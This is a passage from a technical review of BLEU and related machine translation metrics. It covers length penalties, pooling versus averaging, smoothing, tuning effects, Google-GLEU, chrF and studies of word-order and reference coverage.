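A sign test for statistical significance requires a judgement, for each sentence, of which of two systems did better. Because BLEU is not meant for single sentences, researchers had instead taken the full output of system 1, swapped in one sentence from system 2 and checked whether pooled BLEU rose or fell, repeating this for every sentence. Chiang and colleagues applied this procedure to two versions of a system with BLEU scores of 29.6 and 29.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. By this test, the first version was significantly better than the second, and the second was also significantly better than the first.

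The lengths explain the contradiction. The first version's output was 2% longer than the references, and the second's was 3% shorter. When a short sentence from the second version replaces one from the first, the surplus in the other sentences keeps the output long enough to avoid a brevity penalty. The test can repeat this for each sentence in turn, although making all the swaps at once would remove the surplus. In the opposite direction, each longer sentence from the first version reduces the brevity penalty on the whole of the second version's output. Zhao and colleagues found the same contradiction with two systems that scored 0.261 and 0.253.

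In the second case, a system did worse on both halves of a test set but better on the full set. Chiang and colleagues translated Arabic news reports and weblogs into English, first with one system tuned on a mixture of both kinds of text, then with two systems tuned on one kind each. The length ratios below compare the output with the references.

| Test text | Mixed system: BLEU | Length ratio | Specialised systems: BLEU | Length ratio |
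|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

The specialised systems score 3.2 points higher than the mixed system on news and 0.5 higher on weblogs, but 1.1 lower when the two sets of output are pooled. The mixed system writes too much for news, where many of its n-grams match, and too little for weblogs, where few do. Pooling lets the extra words in news make up for the missing words in weblogs, and also gives news more weight in the precisions. The mixed system gained this advantage by accident, because it used about the same number of English words per Arabic word in both genres, while the weblog references were longer relative to the Arabic than the news references.

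In the third case, Chiang and colleagues let a Chinese–English system drop source words instead of translating them, and used tuning to set how often it did so. The system dropped 7.7% of the words in the test set, and BLEU rose from 39.3 to 40.1. Some of this may have been real improvement. Certain Chinese particles have no English counterpart, and in one sentence the system left out part of a name that it had previously translated as "wheat georgia". But in a sentence about urban construction becoming a new hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai, it left out both "urban construction" and "Qinghai".

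To separate the two effects, they built a variant that had to either translate each sentence in full or delete it. Deleting a sentence could not make the others more fluent, because the system translated each sentence independently. This variant discarded 8.6% of the test input, yet its pooled BLEU score of 39.1 was not significantly different from 39.3. A reader would surely notice that one-twelfth of a document was missing.

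### A stricter penalty for length

The repair that Chiang and colleagues proposed is small. When a program adds up the lengths, it counts each candidate only up to the length of its own reference, so surplus words in one sentence can no longer cover for missing words in another. With cᵢ and rᵢ as the lengths of candidate and reference i, the strict brevity penalty is

BP = exp(1 − Σrᵢ / Σmin(cᵢ, rᵢ))

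In the three-sentence example, the full output counts as 6 + 6 + 6 words, the same as the references, and keeps its score of 0.49. Without A, which is a good translation, the output counts as 0 + 6 + 6. The penalty factor is then exp(1 − 18/12), or 0.61, and the score drops from 0.52 to 0.31, which is below the full output's score.

The strict penalty also resolved the real cases, and the sign test no longer gave contradictory results. When the Arabic systems were tuned again with the new metric, the specialised ones scored higher by 0.3 on news, 0.4 on weblogs and 0.2 on both together. The variant that deleted whole sentences scored 34.5, against 36.9 for the system without deletion. When this variant was tuned with the strict metric, it stopped deleting sentences almost entirely. Word deletion continued at a lower rate, 5.0% on the test set, but no longer brought a significant gain.

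How much BLEU penalizes deletion also depends on which reference length it uses. Chiang and colleagues used the most common version at the time, which takes the length of the shortest reference. Papineni and colleagues had used the reference closest in length to the candidate. To compare the two, Zhao and colleagues took a human reference as the candidate and deleted a tenth of its sentences. The score stayed at 1 with the shortest reference, but fell to 0.89 with the closest and to 0.88 with the strict penalty. However, using the closest reference did not prevent the contradiction in the sign test.

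The strict penalty only reduces the problem, since the pooled precisions still mix sentences together. Chiang and colleagues point out that no metric that sums matches and n-grams separately before dividing can be fully decomposable. The strict penalty also does not remove the bias towards statistical systems. In the Chinese evaluation, it lowered the score of the statistical system with the low adequacy rating by nearly 0.02, but that system still scored 0.263 against 0.219 for the rule-based one.

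Chiang and colleagues also tested their metric on the outputs from WMT's 2007 competition. Its average Spearman correlation with four kinds of human judgement was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for ordinary BLEU. They cautioned against giving this result much weight, because changing the settings of a second metric they had designed so that it rewarded superfluous words without limit raised that metric's correlation from 0.72 to 0.79. They attributed this increase to the small number of systems and suggested adding some deliberately bad ones with very short or very long output. A system-level correlation can reveal a fault in a metric only if the output of some system in the sample triggers it.

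### Pooling compared with averaging

The obvious alternative to pooling is to score each sentence and take the mean. The weights do not depend on the output, so improving a sentence's score always improves the mean. Few researchers do this with BLEU. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) reviewed 345 machine translation papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them. Only ten stated how they combined the sentences, and just one of those averaged sentence scores.

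Cavalin and colleagues explain one difference between the methods with a simplified BLEU that has a single n-gram length. If sentence i has mᵢ matches among wᵢ n-grams, and the k sentences together have w n-grams, then

pooled precision = Σ (wᵢ/w) × (mᵢ/wᵢ)

average precision = Σ (1/k) × (mᵢ/wᵢ)

Pooling weights each sentence by its length. For single words, a 40-word candidate counts ten times as much as a four-word one. For 4-grams, it counts 37 times as much, because it contains 37 of them and the short candidate contains only one. Averaging sentence scores gives both candidates the same weight, which is fairer to short sentences but gives more influence to the least reliable scores.

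Chen and Cherry scored each sentence separately but weighted the scores by reference length, so long sentences still counted for more, as they do in pooled BLEU. They compared the result with pooled BLEU on the systems from WMT's 2012 and 2013 competitions, using unsmoothed sentence scores and seven kinds of smoothing.

| | Into English: Pearson | Into English: Spearman | Out of English: Pearson | Out of English: Spearman |
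|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled BLEU | 0.720 | 0.887 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| Weighted average, no smoothing | 0.759 | 0.887 | 0.715 | 0.744 |
| Weighted average, seven kinds of smoothing | 0.754–0.766 | 0.887 | 0.722–0.734 | 0.744–0.748 |

Averaging sentence scores raised the Pearson correlation by about 0.04 for translation into English and made little difference for translation out of English. The Spearman correlations hardly changed, so the averages were more nearly proportional to the human scores but no better at ranking the systems. Even without smoothing, which leaves every sentence that has no matching 4-gram with a score of zero, averaging did as well as pooled BLEU or better. With enough sentences, those zeros do little harm to a comparison of systems, although Chen and Cherry found that smoothing clearly helped on single sentences.

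Cavalin and colleagues report a much larger advantage for averaging and tell researchers to stop pooling. Over three language pairs, the mean system-level Pearson correlation with the MQM scores from the 2023 competition was 0.776 for averaged BLEU and 0.425 for pooled BLEU. With direct assessment scores, the correlations were 0.729 and −0.006. If these numbers were right, most published BLEU scores would be nearly useless even for BLEU's intended purpose.

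There is good reason to doubt the results Cavalin and colleagues report. Their paper includes a third version of BLEU, based on bootstrap resampling. For each system, the program draws 1,000 sentences at random from the test set, with repetition allowed, and computes pooled BLEU on them. It repeats this 1,000 times and takes the mean. Each draw contains the sentences in roughly their original proportions, so the mean should nearly equal pooled BLEU on the original test set. In the 2002 experiment, the mean over blocks of only 25 sentences came within about 0.003 of pooled BLEU. But Cavalin and colleagues report an average of 0.43 for the bootstrap version and 0.29 for pooled BLEU over the same 492 sets of system output, with a correlation of only 0.53 between the two.

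Their figures for pooled BLEU also conflict with the official results for the same competition. Freitag and colleagues computed pooled BLEU with the same program, sacrebleu, at its default settings, and found system-level correlations of 0.917 for English–German, 0.769 for Hebrew–English and 0.734 for Chinese–English. The mean is 0.81, almost double their 0.425 for pooled BLEU and slightly above their figure for averaged BLEU. On direct assessment scores, official pooled BLEU put 77% of system pairs in the same order as people did, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of zero.

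Other numbers in the two papers agree well. Cavalin and colleagues give 0.923 for the neural metric CometKiwi, which they list as COMET, and the three official correlations for CometKiwi also average 0.923. They give 0.806 for the averaged version of chrF, a metric that counts matching runs of characters. The official chrF scores, which are also averages over sentences, have a mean correlation of 0.82. The discrepancy appears only in the pooled scores, so a difference in the human data is unlikely to be the cause.

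Another experiment by Cavalin and colleagues suggests an error in their computation. They took random samples of 1, 10 and 100 sentences and correlated the scores on these samples with the bootstrap scores. As expected, the averaged scores agreed better as the samples grew, but the pooled scores barely improved. They concluded that pooling a whole test set is like scoring a single sentence. A simpler explanation would be that their program scored only one sentence. This mistake is easy to make with Sacrebleu. Lightning AI's *Sacre BLEU Score* explains that the original program expects one list for each set of references, whereas Lightning AI's version expects one list for each sentence. Someone who arranges the lists wrongly could get a score for the first sentence alone.

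That remains a guess. The version published at AAAI in 2025 repeats the preprint's figures and does not explain why the bootstrap and pooled scores differ. Until someone explains the difference, the large advantage the paper reports for averaging is not usable evidence, and the small advantage that Chen and Cherry measured is the better estimate.

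## Experiments that change one part of the formula

Pooling limits the effect of a single zero count, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a score for each sentence. To get usable sentence scores, researchers have had to change BLEU itself. They have altered nearly every part of the formula and compared the results with human judgements of single sentences. The improvement in agreement from each change roughly shows how much the original part was reducing it.

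### Ways to fill in a zero

In 2004, Lin and Och proposed the best-known fix, add-one smoothing, which adds one to both the number of matches and the total for all n-grams of two words or more. Candidate A, "the meeting was shifted to friday", has precisions of 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0/3. Smoothing turns the last three into 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and the BLEU score rises from 0 to 0.49. It also lets very short candidates score above zero. The perfect translation "see you friday" has a 4-gram precision of 0/0, which becomes 1/1, so its BLEU score is 1. A candidate that shares no words with the reference still scores zero, because smoothing doesn't change the single-word counts.

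Other methods change a count only if it is zero. The simplest replaces the zero with a small constant. With a constant of 0.1, A's 4-gram precision becomes 0.1/3 and its score 0.25. The official NIST scoring script instead gives the first n-gram length without a match a count of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. A has only one such length, so its 4-gram precision becomes 0.5/3 and its score 0.38.

Chen and Cherry combined two ideas of their own. To offset the inflated precisions of short candidates, they adapted the halving rule to give these candidates smaller substitutes. The first zero becomes ln(c)/5, where c is the number of words in the candidate. This is 0.36 for six words and 0.60 for twenty. They then average each count with its neighbours, on the assumption that the numbers of matches at similar lengths should be similar:

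m′ₙ = (m′ₙ₋₁ + mₙ + mₙ₊₁) / 3

Here mₙ is the number of matching n-grams of n words, with any zero replaced by its substitute, and m′ₙ is the averaged number. The series starts with m′₀ = m₁ + 1. For A, this raises the number of 4-gram matches from 0 to 0.59 and the score to 0.42.

The table shows these methods applied to four six-word candidates for the reference "the meeting was moved to friday". Candidate B is the wrong translation that ends in "monday".

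| Smoothing | A ("shifted") | B ("monday") | "the meeting was moved" + two nonsense words | "the" six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Constant of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| NIST halving rule | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Combined method | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Add-one | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

Smoothing separates A from a string of repeated words, which unsmoothed BLEU cannot do. A still scores below B in every row, because B has more of the longer matches and any method that gives more credit for more matches rewards them. A also scores below the candidate that ends in nonsense, although A has one more correct word.

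### How much smoothing helps

Chen and Cherry tested seven smoothing methods on data from the 2012 and 2013 WMT competitions to find out how often smoothing changes a comparison for the better. The data covered translation between English and French, Spanish, German, Czech and Russian, with more than 585,000 human comparisons of two translations of the same sentence. They had chosen the constants, such as the 0.1 above, on separate data from 2008. The figures below are sentence-level values of Kendall's tau.

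| Smoothing | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| Constant of 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.178 |
| NIST halving rule | 0.224 | 0.178 |
| Add-one | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Combined method | 0.236 | 0.187 |

The other three methods fall between the halving rule and the combined method. Any smoothing adds about 0.06, and choosing the best method instead of the worst adds only about 0.01 more.

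The unsmoothed figures depend heavily on how ties are treated, since so many translations score zero. Chen and Cherry counted each tied pair as half an agreement and half a disagreement, so it adds nothing to the numerator of tau but still counts in the denominator. They did not report how many pairs were tied. If 30% were, unsmoothed BLEU's tau would be 0.165/0.7, or 0.236, on the pairs it did separate, which equals the best smoothing method's result on all pairs. Smoothing may therefore help mainly by separating pairs that BLEU had tied, rather than by correcting pairs it had ranked wrongly.

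Other rules for ties would have greatly changed the apparent benefit of smoothing. With the same 30% of ties, WMT's 2012 rule, which counts a metric's tie as a disagreement, would have lowered the unsmoothed tau to −0.135 and made smoothing appear to help a great deal. The 2013 rule, which drops ties, would have made smoothing appear useless. *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task* (Macháček and Bojar, 2014) describes an entry designed to give nearly every translation of a sentence the same score. For translation into English, its tau was −0.996 under the 2012 rule, 0.002 under the 2014 rule and 0.676 under the 2013 rule, higher than that of any serious metric.

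Once BLEU has been smoothed, the rule for handling ties makes little difference. For translation into English, the smoothed sentence-level BLEU that the organisers ran in 2014 had a tau of 0.258, 0.285 or 0.293, depending on the rule. The first two figures differ by the share of ties, which was therefore only about 3%.

Zero counts are a fault in BLEU, but they account for only a minor part of its weakness on single sentences. With ties counted as half right, the combined method raises the share of pairs that BLEU orders correctly from 58% to 62% for translation into English, and from 56% to 59% for translation out of English. Guessing would get 50%. No metric can reach 100%, because the judges disagree with each other, but other metrics have come closer than BLEU. On the 2014 data, the organisers' smoothed BLEU scored 0.285, Chen and Cherry's smoothed version scored 0.294, and the best metric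 scored 0.386. The gap between smoothed BLEU and the best metric was larger than the gain from smoothing in the earlier test.

### What happens when a system is tuned on smoothed scores

Tuning a translation system to a metric tests the metric more severely than comparing its scores with human judgements, because the tuning algorithm searches for whatever output scores highest on the metric. Nakov and colleagues studied pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), an algorithm that developers used to set the weights of statistical translation systems. PRO takes pairs of translations of the same sentence, keeps the pairs with the largest differences in smoothed BLEU, and learns weights that favour the higher-scoring translation in each pair. Developers had noticed that systems tuned with PRO produced translations that were too short.

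Nakov and colleagues suspected that add-one smoothing makes BLEU penalise short candidates too little. Adding one to the number of matches amounts to assuming that the reference contains one more n-gram, which the candidate also contains. A reference with an extra n-gram should be one word longer, but the brevity penalty still uses the original length, so precision rises while the penalty stays the same.

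They tested this on Arabic–English translation with two data sets, one from a NIST evaluation with four references per sentence and one of TED talks with a single reference. They also swapped the tuning and test sets for the talks. The table gives the ratio of the system's output length to the reference length on the tuning set.

| Score used for tuning | NIST | Talks | Talks, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
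| BLEU with add-one smoothing | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| BLEU without smoothing | 0.987 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Add-one, minus the precision score for no matches | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Add-one, with one word added to the reference length | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| Both of these changes | 0.992 | 0.996 | 1.003 |
| Add-one, reference lengths rescaled after each round | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Add-one, with a bonus for output longer than the reference | 0.992 | 1.024 | 1.033 |
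| BLEU pooled over many sentences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Smoothing is only part of the cause. Without it, the system recovers about a third of the missing length on the NIST data, slightly less on the talks, and almost nothing when the sets are swapped. Adding a word to the reference length recovers much more, but it would lengthen the output whatever the cause, because a candidate must then be longer than its reference to avoid the brevity penalty.

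Only pooling produces output of exactly the right length on all three tuning sets. When an algorithm scores each sentence alone, extra words lower that sentence's precision and bring no benefit elsewhere, so every sentence tends to come out too short. The algorithm still works as intended, since on the talks PRO with add-one smoothing reached a higher mean sentence score than the version that used pooled BLEU (32.03 against 31.50). But its pooled score was lower (26.96 against 27.06).

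The problem also occurs when MIRA, another tuning algorithm, scores sentences individually. MIRA normally scores each sentence together with counts from others, and its length ratios were between 0.998 and 1.006. When Nakov and colleagues made it use add-one smoothing on single sentences, the ratios fell to between 0.974 and 0.986. Its output was still longer than PRO's, so some of PRO's shortening comes from its own procedure.

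The practical losses were small. The best repair raised test-set BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, by 0.37 points on the NIST data and 0.65 on the swapped talks. No one asked people whether the longer translations were better.

Chen and Cherry also tuned translation systems, from Chinese and Arabic into English, and found that the choice of smoothing barely mattered. With a small set of adjustable weights, all seven methods and unsmoothed BLEU produced systems within 0.3 points of each other on every test set, with no significant differences. With nearly 7,000 weights, the combined method did significantly better than unsmoothed BLEU on three of four test sets. On the fourth, unsmoothed BLEU did significantly better than every smoothing method.

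The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chen and Cherry's methods all change the match counts and leave the brevity penalty alone, while the repairs that worked best for Nakov and colleagues changed how the score handles length. Chen and Cherry also weighted each sentence by the length of its reference and did not report output length, so the same fault may have gone unnoticed in their systems.

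### Taking BLEU apart

If smoothing removes only a small part of the weakness, the rest must come from the formula's structure, the use of word overlap itself, or the human scores. Song and colleagues examined the structure by replacing BLEU's components separately and in combination. They used 10,278 pairs of translations from the WMT competitions of 2009 to 2011, between English and Spanish, French or German. At least two people had compared each pair, and at least 60% of those people had agreed, which removes some of the noise in the human data. Unless otherwise stated in the table, each version uses add-one smoothing and n-grams of up to four words.

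| Version of the formula | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Standard BLEU | 0.212 |
| Without clipping | 0.210 |
| Without the brevity penalty | 0.188 |
| Recall in place of precision, brevity penalty kept | 0.194 |
| Recall in place of precision, no brevity penalty | 0.239 |
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean | 0.229 |
| Arithmetic mean, no smoothing | 0.235 |
| N-grams of one and two words only | 0.230 |
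| Single words only | 0.228 |
| Arithmetic mean of recalls, no brevity penalty | 0.246 |
| Recall of single words, no brevity penalty | 0.273 |

Clipping makes almost no difference in these experiments because real systems rarely produce repetitions like "the the the". Replacing the geometric mean with an arithmetic mean improves agreement with human judgement, and improves it more without smoothing. A single zero precision doesn't make the arithmetic mean zero, so smoothing is unnecessary, and the counts it adds only make the score less accurate.

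Recall is useful only without the brevity penalty. Recall already falls when a candidate leaves out part of the reference, so adding the penalty counts the same omission twice. Precision does need the penalty, and tau falls to 0.188 without it. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* (Lin and Och, 2004) had already suggested that recall could replace the penalty, and the results support this. Among versions that count only single words, replacing precision and the penalty with recall raises tau from 0.228 to 0.273, the largest gain in the table from a change of this kind.

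The crudest version, the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate, gives the best result. "The meeting was shifted to friday" and "the meeting was moved to monday" both score 5/6, so the faithful translation at least ties with the wrong one. But "friday to moved was meeting the" scores 1, as does the complete reference followed by any amount of nonsense. A measure that ignores word order can agree best with people only if the systems in the sample rarely scramble words in a way that decides the comparison.

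Long n-grams were more useful in an earlier experiment. Lin and Och took 872 Chinese sentences, had one system produce 1,024 alternative translations of each, and checked how high smoothed BLEU ranked the human references among them. The references were on average 35% of the way down the list when BLEU used only single words, and 23% of the way down when it used n-grams of up to four words. Maximum lengths from three to nine did about equally well. Long n-grams evidently help to tell human writing from machine output. They may help less when both translations come from machines with similar faults, as they did in Song and colleagues' data.

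Ties make the figure of 0.273 hard to interpret. For a reference of r words, single-word recall can take only r + 1 values, so two translations of the same sentence will often score the same. Song and colleagues write that they ignored ties. If so, and if 22% of the pairs were tied, including those pairs in the total would lower 0.273 to about 0.212, the figure for standard BLEU. But they also write that they followed WMT's 2011 procedure, which counted a metric's ties as disagreements, and that they left out ordinary unsmoothed BLEU because its tau was very low. One would expect a very low tau if ties counted against a metric. If they did, single-word recall reached 0.273 despite its ties, which makes the result more impressive.

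A test on new data confirms the advantage of recall, though not its exact size. Song and colleagues entered two simplified versions of BLEU in WMT's 2013 competition, one based on precision and one on recall. *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task* (Macháček and Bojar, 2013) reports that, for translation into English, the recall version had an average tau of 0.257, compared with 0.197 for the precision version and 0.187 for ordinary sentence-level BLEU. For translation out of English, the figures were 0.133, 0.108 and 0.100. The recall version had the highest average of all the metrics that covered every language pair. The organisers ignored ties that year, so metrics were not penalised for producing them.

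The gains mostly disappear when the metric scores whole systems. On data from WMT's 2008 competition, Song and colleagues found an average Spearman correlation of 0.796 for standard BLEU, 0.801 for BLEU with the arithmetic mean, and 0.793 for the arithmetic mean of recalls without a brevity penalty.

Song and colleagues also tuned five German–English systems, each on a different version of the formula, and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rank the output for 50 sentences. The judges preferred the system tuned on the arithmetic mean to the one tuned on BLEU in 31% of comparisons and preferred the BLEU system in 27%, a difference that falls short of the usual standard for significance (p < 0.07). The system tuned on recall with a brevity penalty lost to the BLEU system by 28% to 32%. They did not tune a system on single-word recall, the version with the best sentence-level result and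 the most obvious loopholes. They warn that WMT's data comes mostly from systems built to score well on BLEU, and that designing a metric from such data alone is dangerous.

### Google-GLEU

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Google's translation team defined its reward for single sentences without a geometric mean or a brevity penalty. The formula adds up the matching n-grams of one to four words and divides by the number of such n-grams in the candidate, which gives a precision, or in the reference, which gives a recall. Google-GLEU is the lower of the two. If M is the number of matches, and C and R are the numbers of n-grams in the candidate and the reference, then

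Google-GLEU = M / max(C, R)

A six-word sentence has 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 n-grams. Candidate A matches nine of them and scores 0.50, while B matches fourteen and scores 0.78. Having no matches at one n-gram length does not by itself reduce the score to zero, and a perfect three-word translation scores 6/6 without a special rule. The formula also corrects one of BLEU's comparisons. BLEU gives the fragment "the meeting was moved to" 0.82 and the complete sentence with a surplus "instead" at the end 0.81. This formula gives the fragment 0.78 (a recall of 14/18) and the longer sentence 0.82 (a precision of 18/22).

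Google-GLEU still scores the candidate with the wrong day much higher than the one with a good synonym, because an error in the middle of a sentence lowers the score more than one at the end, as in BLEU. The candidate that ends in two nonsense words scores 10/18, or 0.56, which is also higher than A's score.

The team reported that Google-GLEU correlated well with BLEU on whole test sets, but gave no figure for its agreement with people on single sentences. The results of training on it offer indirect evidence. The team first trained models in the usual way, to maximise the probability of the reference translations, and then trained them further with Google-GLEU as the reward. For English–French translation, the average BLEU score of eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development data.

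People who knew both languages then rated 500 English–French examples on a scale from 0 to 6. The neural systems in this comparison each combined eight models.

| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before the extra training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after the extra training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

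Switching from the phrase-based to the neural system raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. Extra training then raised BLEU by another 0.81 points. At the same rate, the human rating should have risen by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. Google's team suggested that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU and human judgement differ. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The team was doubtful enough to leave the extra training out of its later experiments on Google's production data.

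Training on an n-gram score can also produce output that human judges prefer. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used GLEU, the metric for grammatical error correction, as the reward for each sentence. The resulting system beat a conventionally trained one both on GLEU and in rankings by human judges. Many sentences in that task need only small changes, so good output may be more likely to share many n-grams with the reference.

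### Characters instead of words

Every change so far keeps the rule that a word either matches completely or not at all. If the reference reads "police killed the gunman" and the system writes "police kill the gunman", BLEU treats "kill" as no better than an unrelated word. Popović (2015), in *CHRF*, dropped this rule by counting runs of characters. The metric, chrF, ignores spaces and uses character n-grams of one to six characters. It takes the arithmetic mean of the six precisions, P, and of the six recalls, R, and combines them:

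chrFβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The parameter β sets the importance of recall relative to precision. At β = 1 the two count equally, and the score is their harmonic mean. Popović also tried β = 3, a value she chose arbitrarily, and called that version chrF3. The usual setting today is β = 2, according to *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page from the translation software company Language Weaver.

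Popović also tested a word-based F-score, which combines precision and recall in a similar way for n-grams of up to four words, so the experiment isolates the effect of using characters. The figures below are sentence-level tau values on WMT's 2014 data, averaged over five language pairs in each direction. The BLEU results come from Macháček and Bojar, who used the same rule for ties.

| Metric | Into English | Out of English |
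|---|---|---|
| Smoothed sentence-level BLEU | 0.285 | 0.269 |
| Chen and Cherry's smoothed BLEU | 0.294 | 0.277 |
| Word F-score | 0.270 | 0.264 |
| chrF | 0.338 | 0.314 |
| chrF3 | 0.343 | 0.331 |

The word F-score does no better than smoothed BLEU, even though it includes recall. Moving from words to characters then adds 0.068 to tau into English and 0.050 out of English. Tau rises in all ten directions, by between 0.042 for English–German and 0.119 for Hindi–English. Giving recall more weight adds only 0.005 into English and 0.017 out of English. Song and colleagues also found little benefit in mixing precision and recall, despite the large gain from recall in their experiment. Their best mixture weighted recall nine times as heavily as precision but reached only 0.218, barely above standard BLEU's 0.212.

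Tau is about 0.05 higher for chrF3 than for Chen and Cherry's smoothed BLEU, both into and out of English. For translation into English, chrF3 orders 67% of the pairs correctly and smoothed BLEU 65%, counting ties as half right.

In the meeting example, chrF brings the two candidates much closer together. If each character n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.78. With chrF3, A rises to 0.75 and B stays at 0.78. A single wrong word no longer affects half of the sentence's n-grams, because most runs of up to six characters lie outside it. But B still scores higher, even though it has the wrong day. The words "monday" and "friday" share their last three letters, while "shifted" and "moved" share only their last two.

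## Test cases where word overlap and quality come apart

Researchers can change how BLEU averages its precisions, how it penalises length and whether it matches words or characters, but the score still depends only on how much text the candidate shares with a reference. To find the limits of that approach, they have built test cases from sentences whose quality is known in advance and scored them. Such a test can prove that a failure exists and show how it arises, but not how often real systems produce sentences of that kind.

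### Thousands of sentences with the same score

BLEU counts matching n-grams but ignores where in the sentence they occur. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how much word order can vary without lowering the score. Their example is a machine translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida". They compared it with four reference translations and split it between any two neighbouring words whose 2-gram appears in none of the references, counting punctuation marks as words.

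| Chunk | Words | Matching 2-grams | Matching 3-grams | Matching 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| appeared calm | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| when | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| he was | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| taken | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to the American plane | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| , | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| which will | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to Miami , Florida . | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Every 2-gram inside a matching 3-gram or 4-gram also matches, so no match of any length crosses from one chunk to the next. Shuffling the chunks therefore loses no matches. One reordering, which begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm", scores 0.42, the same as the original.

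A candidate of k words with b matching 2-grams has k − b chunks, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders. Here there are 8 chunks, so there are 8!, or 40,320, orders. None can score lower than the original, and some may score higher because shuffling can create new matches where chunks meet.

Word choice can vary even more without changing the score. "When" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so "black" and "helicopters" could replace them. A candidate can also combine pieces of different references. Callison-Burch and colleagues built one that starts "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him". It has as many matches of each length as the original and also scores 0.42.

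They argue that people would never rate all these variants as equally good, so BLEU must give the same score to sentences of different quality. This is correct, but they call it "a theoretical point" themselves, and it has little bearing on practice because no translation system shuffles chunks at random. The number of variants also falls quickly as translations improve. For one system in a 2005 evaluation, some sentences had more than 10⁷³ possible orders, whereas a twenty-word candidate with sixteen matching 2-grams has only 24.

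A similar case occurs in real output. The reference reports that Kharazi would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One translation is garbled and leaves out the boycott. It has 27 matching words, 20 2-grams, 15 3-grams and 10 4-grams. Another clearly includes the boycott, with the words "will not attend the conference", and its counts are 24, 19, 15 and 12. Before any brevity penalty, the garbled sentence scores about 0.6 and the clear one 0.57. Two judges gave the garbled sentence 3 and 2 out of 5 for both adequacy and fluency, and gave the clear one 5 and 4 for both. However, the clear translation was not purely machine output, because English speakers had chosen among machine-translated phrases and edited the result.

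### One meaning, billions of sentences

BLEU can also give very different scores to equally good translations. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the reference "This did not bother anybody." The candidate "Nobody was bothered by this." means the same but shares only "this" and the full stop. Even "This didn't bother anybody." shares no 4-gram with the reference, so without smoothing both candidates score zero.

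A reference is one of a huge number of valid translations. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count them for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. Annotators entered alternatives for short phrases, such as "prime minister", "PM" and "head of government", then combined these into longer phrases and whole sentences. Software stored the result as a network in which every path is a translation. For the Arabic sentences, one annotator's network contained a median of 1.5 million translations, and the combined networks of all annotators contained 21 billion. For Chinese, the figures were 5.2 million and 26 billion.

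These counts are rough. Three English speakers checked 1,836 sentences from the networks for grammar but not meaning, and 90% of the sentences were judged grammatical by at least one of them. The networks also missed many valid translations. To turn an independent human translation into the nearest sentence in the network, Dreyer and Marcu had to make edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of these edits were for minor differences such as an optional "the", "this" in place of "that", or a variant spelling.

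Human translators often fail to match one another because a sentence can be translated in many ways. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) took a Chinese–English test set with four human translations and scored each against the other three. The human translations averaged a BLEU score of 38.2 over the whole set. Google Translate, also scored against three references at a time, got 41.8. A system that favours common wording is more likely to match a reference than a translator who chooses a less usual phrase, so the higher score doesn't mean that Google Translate translated better than people.

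### More references, and different ones

If the references are too small a sample, adding more should help. Dreyer and Marcu tested this on single sentences by comparing smoothed BLEU with HTER, a measure based on the edits a person makes to correct a translation. Going from one reference to four raised the Pearson correlation from 0.512 to 0.675 for Arabic and from 0.464 to 0.608 for Chinese. Their metric, HyTER, counts the edits between a candidate and the nearest sentence in a network of reference translations. With the largest networks, its correlation was 0.647 for Arabic and 0.668 for Chinese, so for Arabic, HyTER with billions of references did no better than BLEU with four.

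Bawden and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Two native English speakers wrote five paraphrases of each reference for 500 sentences translated from German, making them as different as possible without changing the meaning. Kendall's tau for single sentences rose only from 0.026 to 0.063. The extra references corrected BLEU's choice in 8.30% of the comparisons between two translations, but reversed a correct choice in 6.46%. Bad translations can also match the n-grams that extra references add. The net gain of 1.84% of comparisons accounts for the whole increase in tau, which rises by twice that share.

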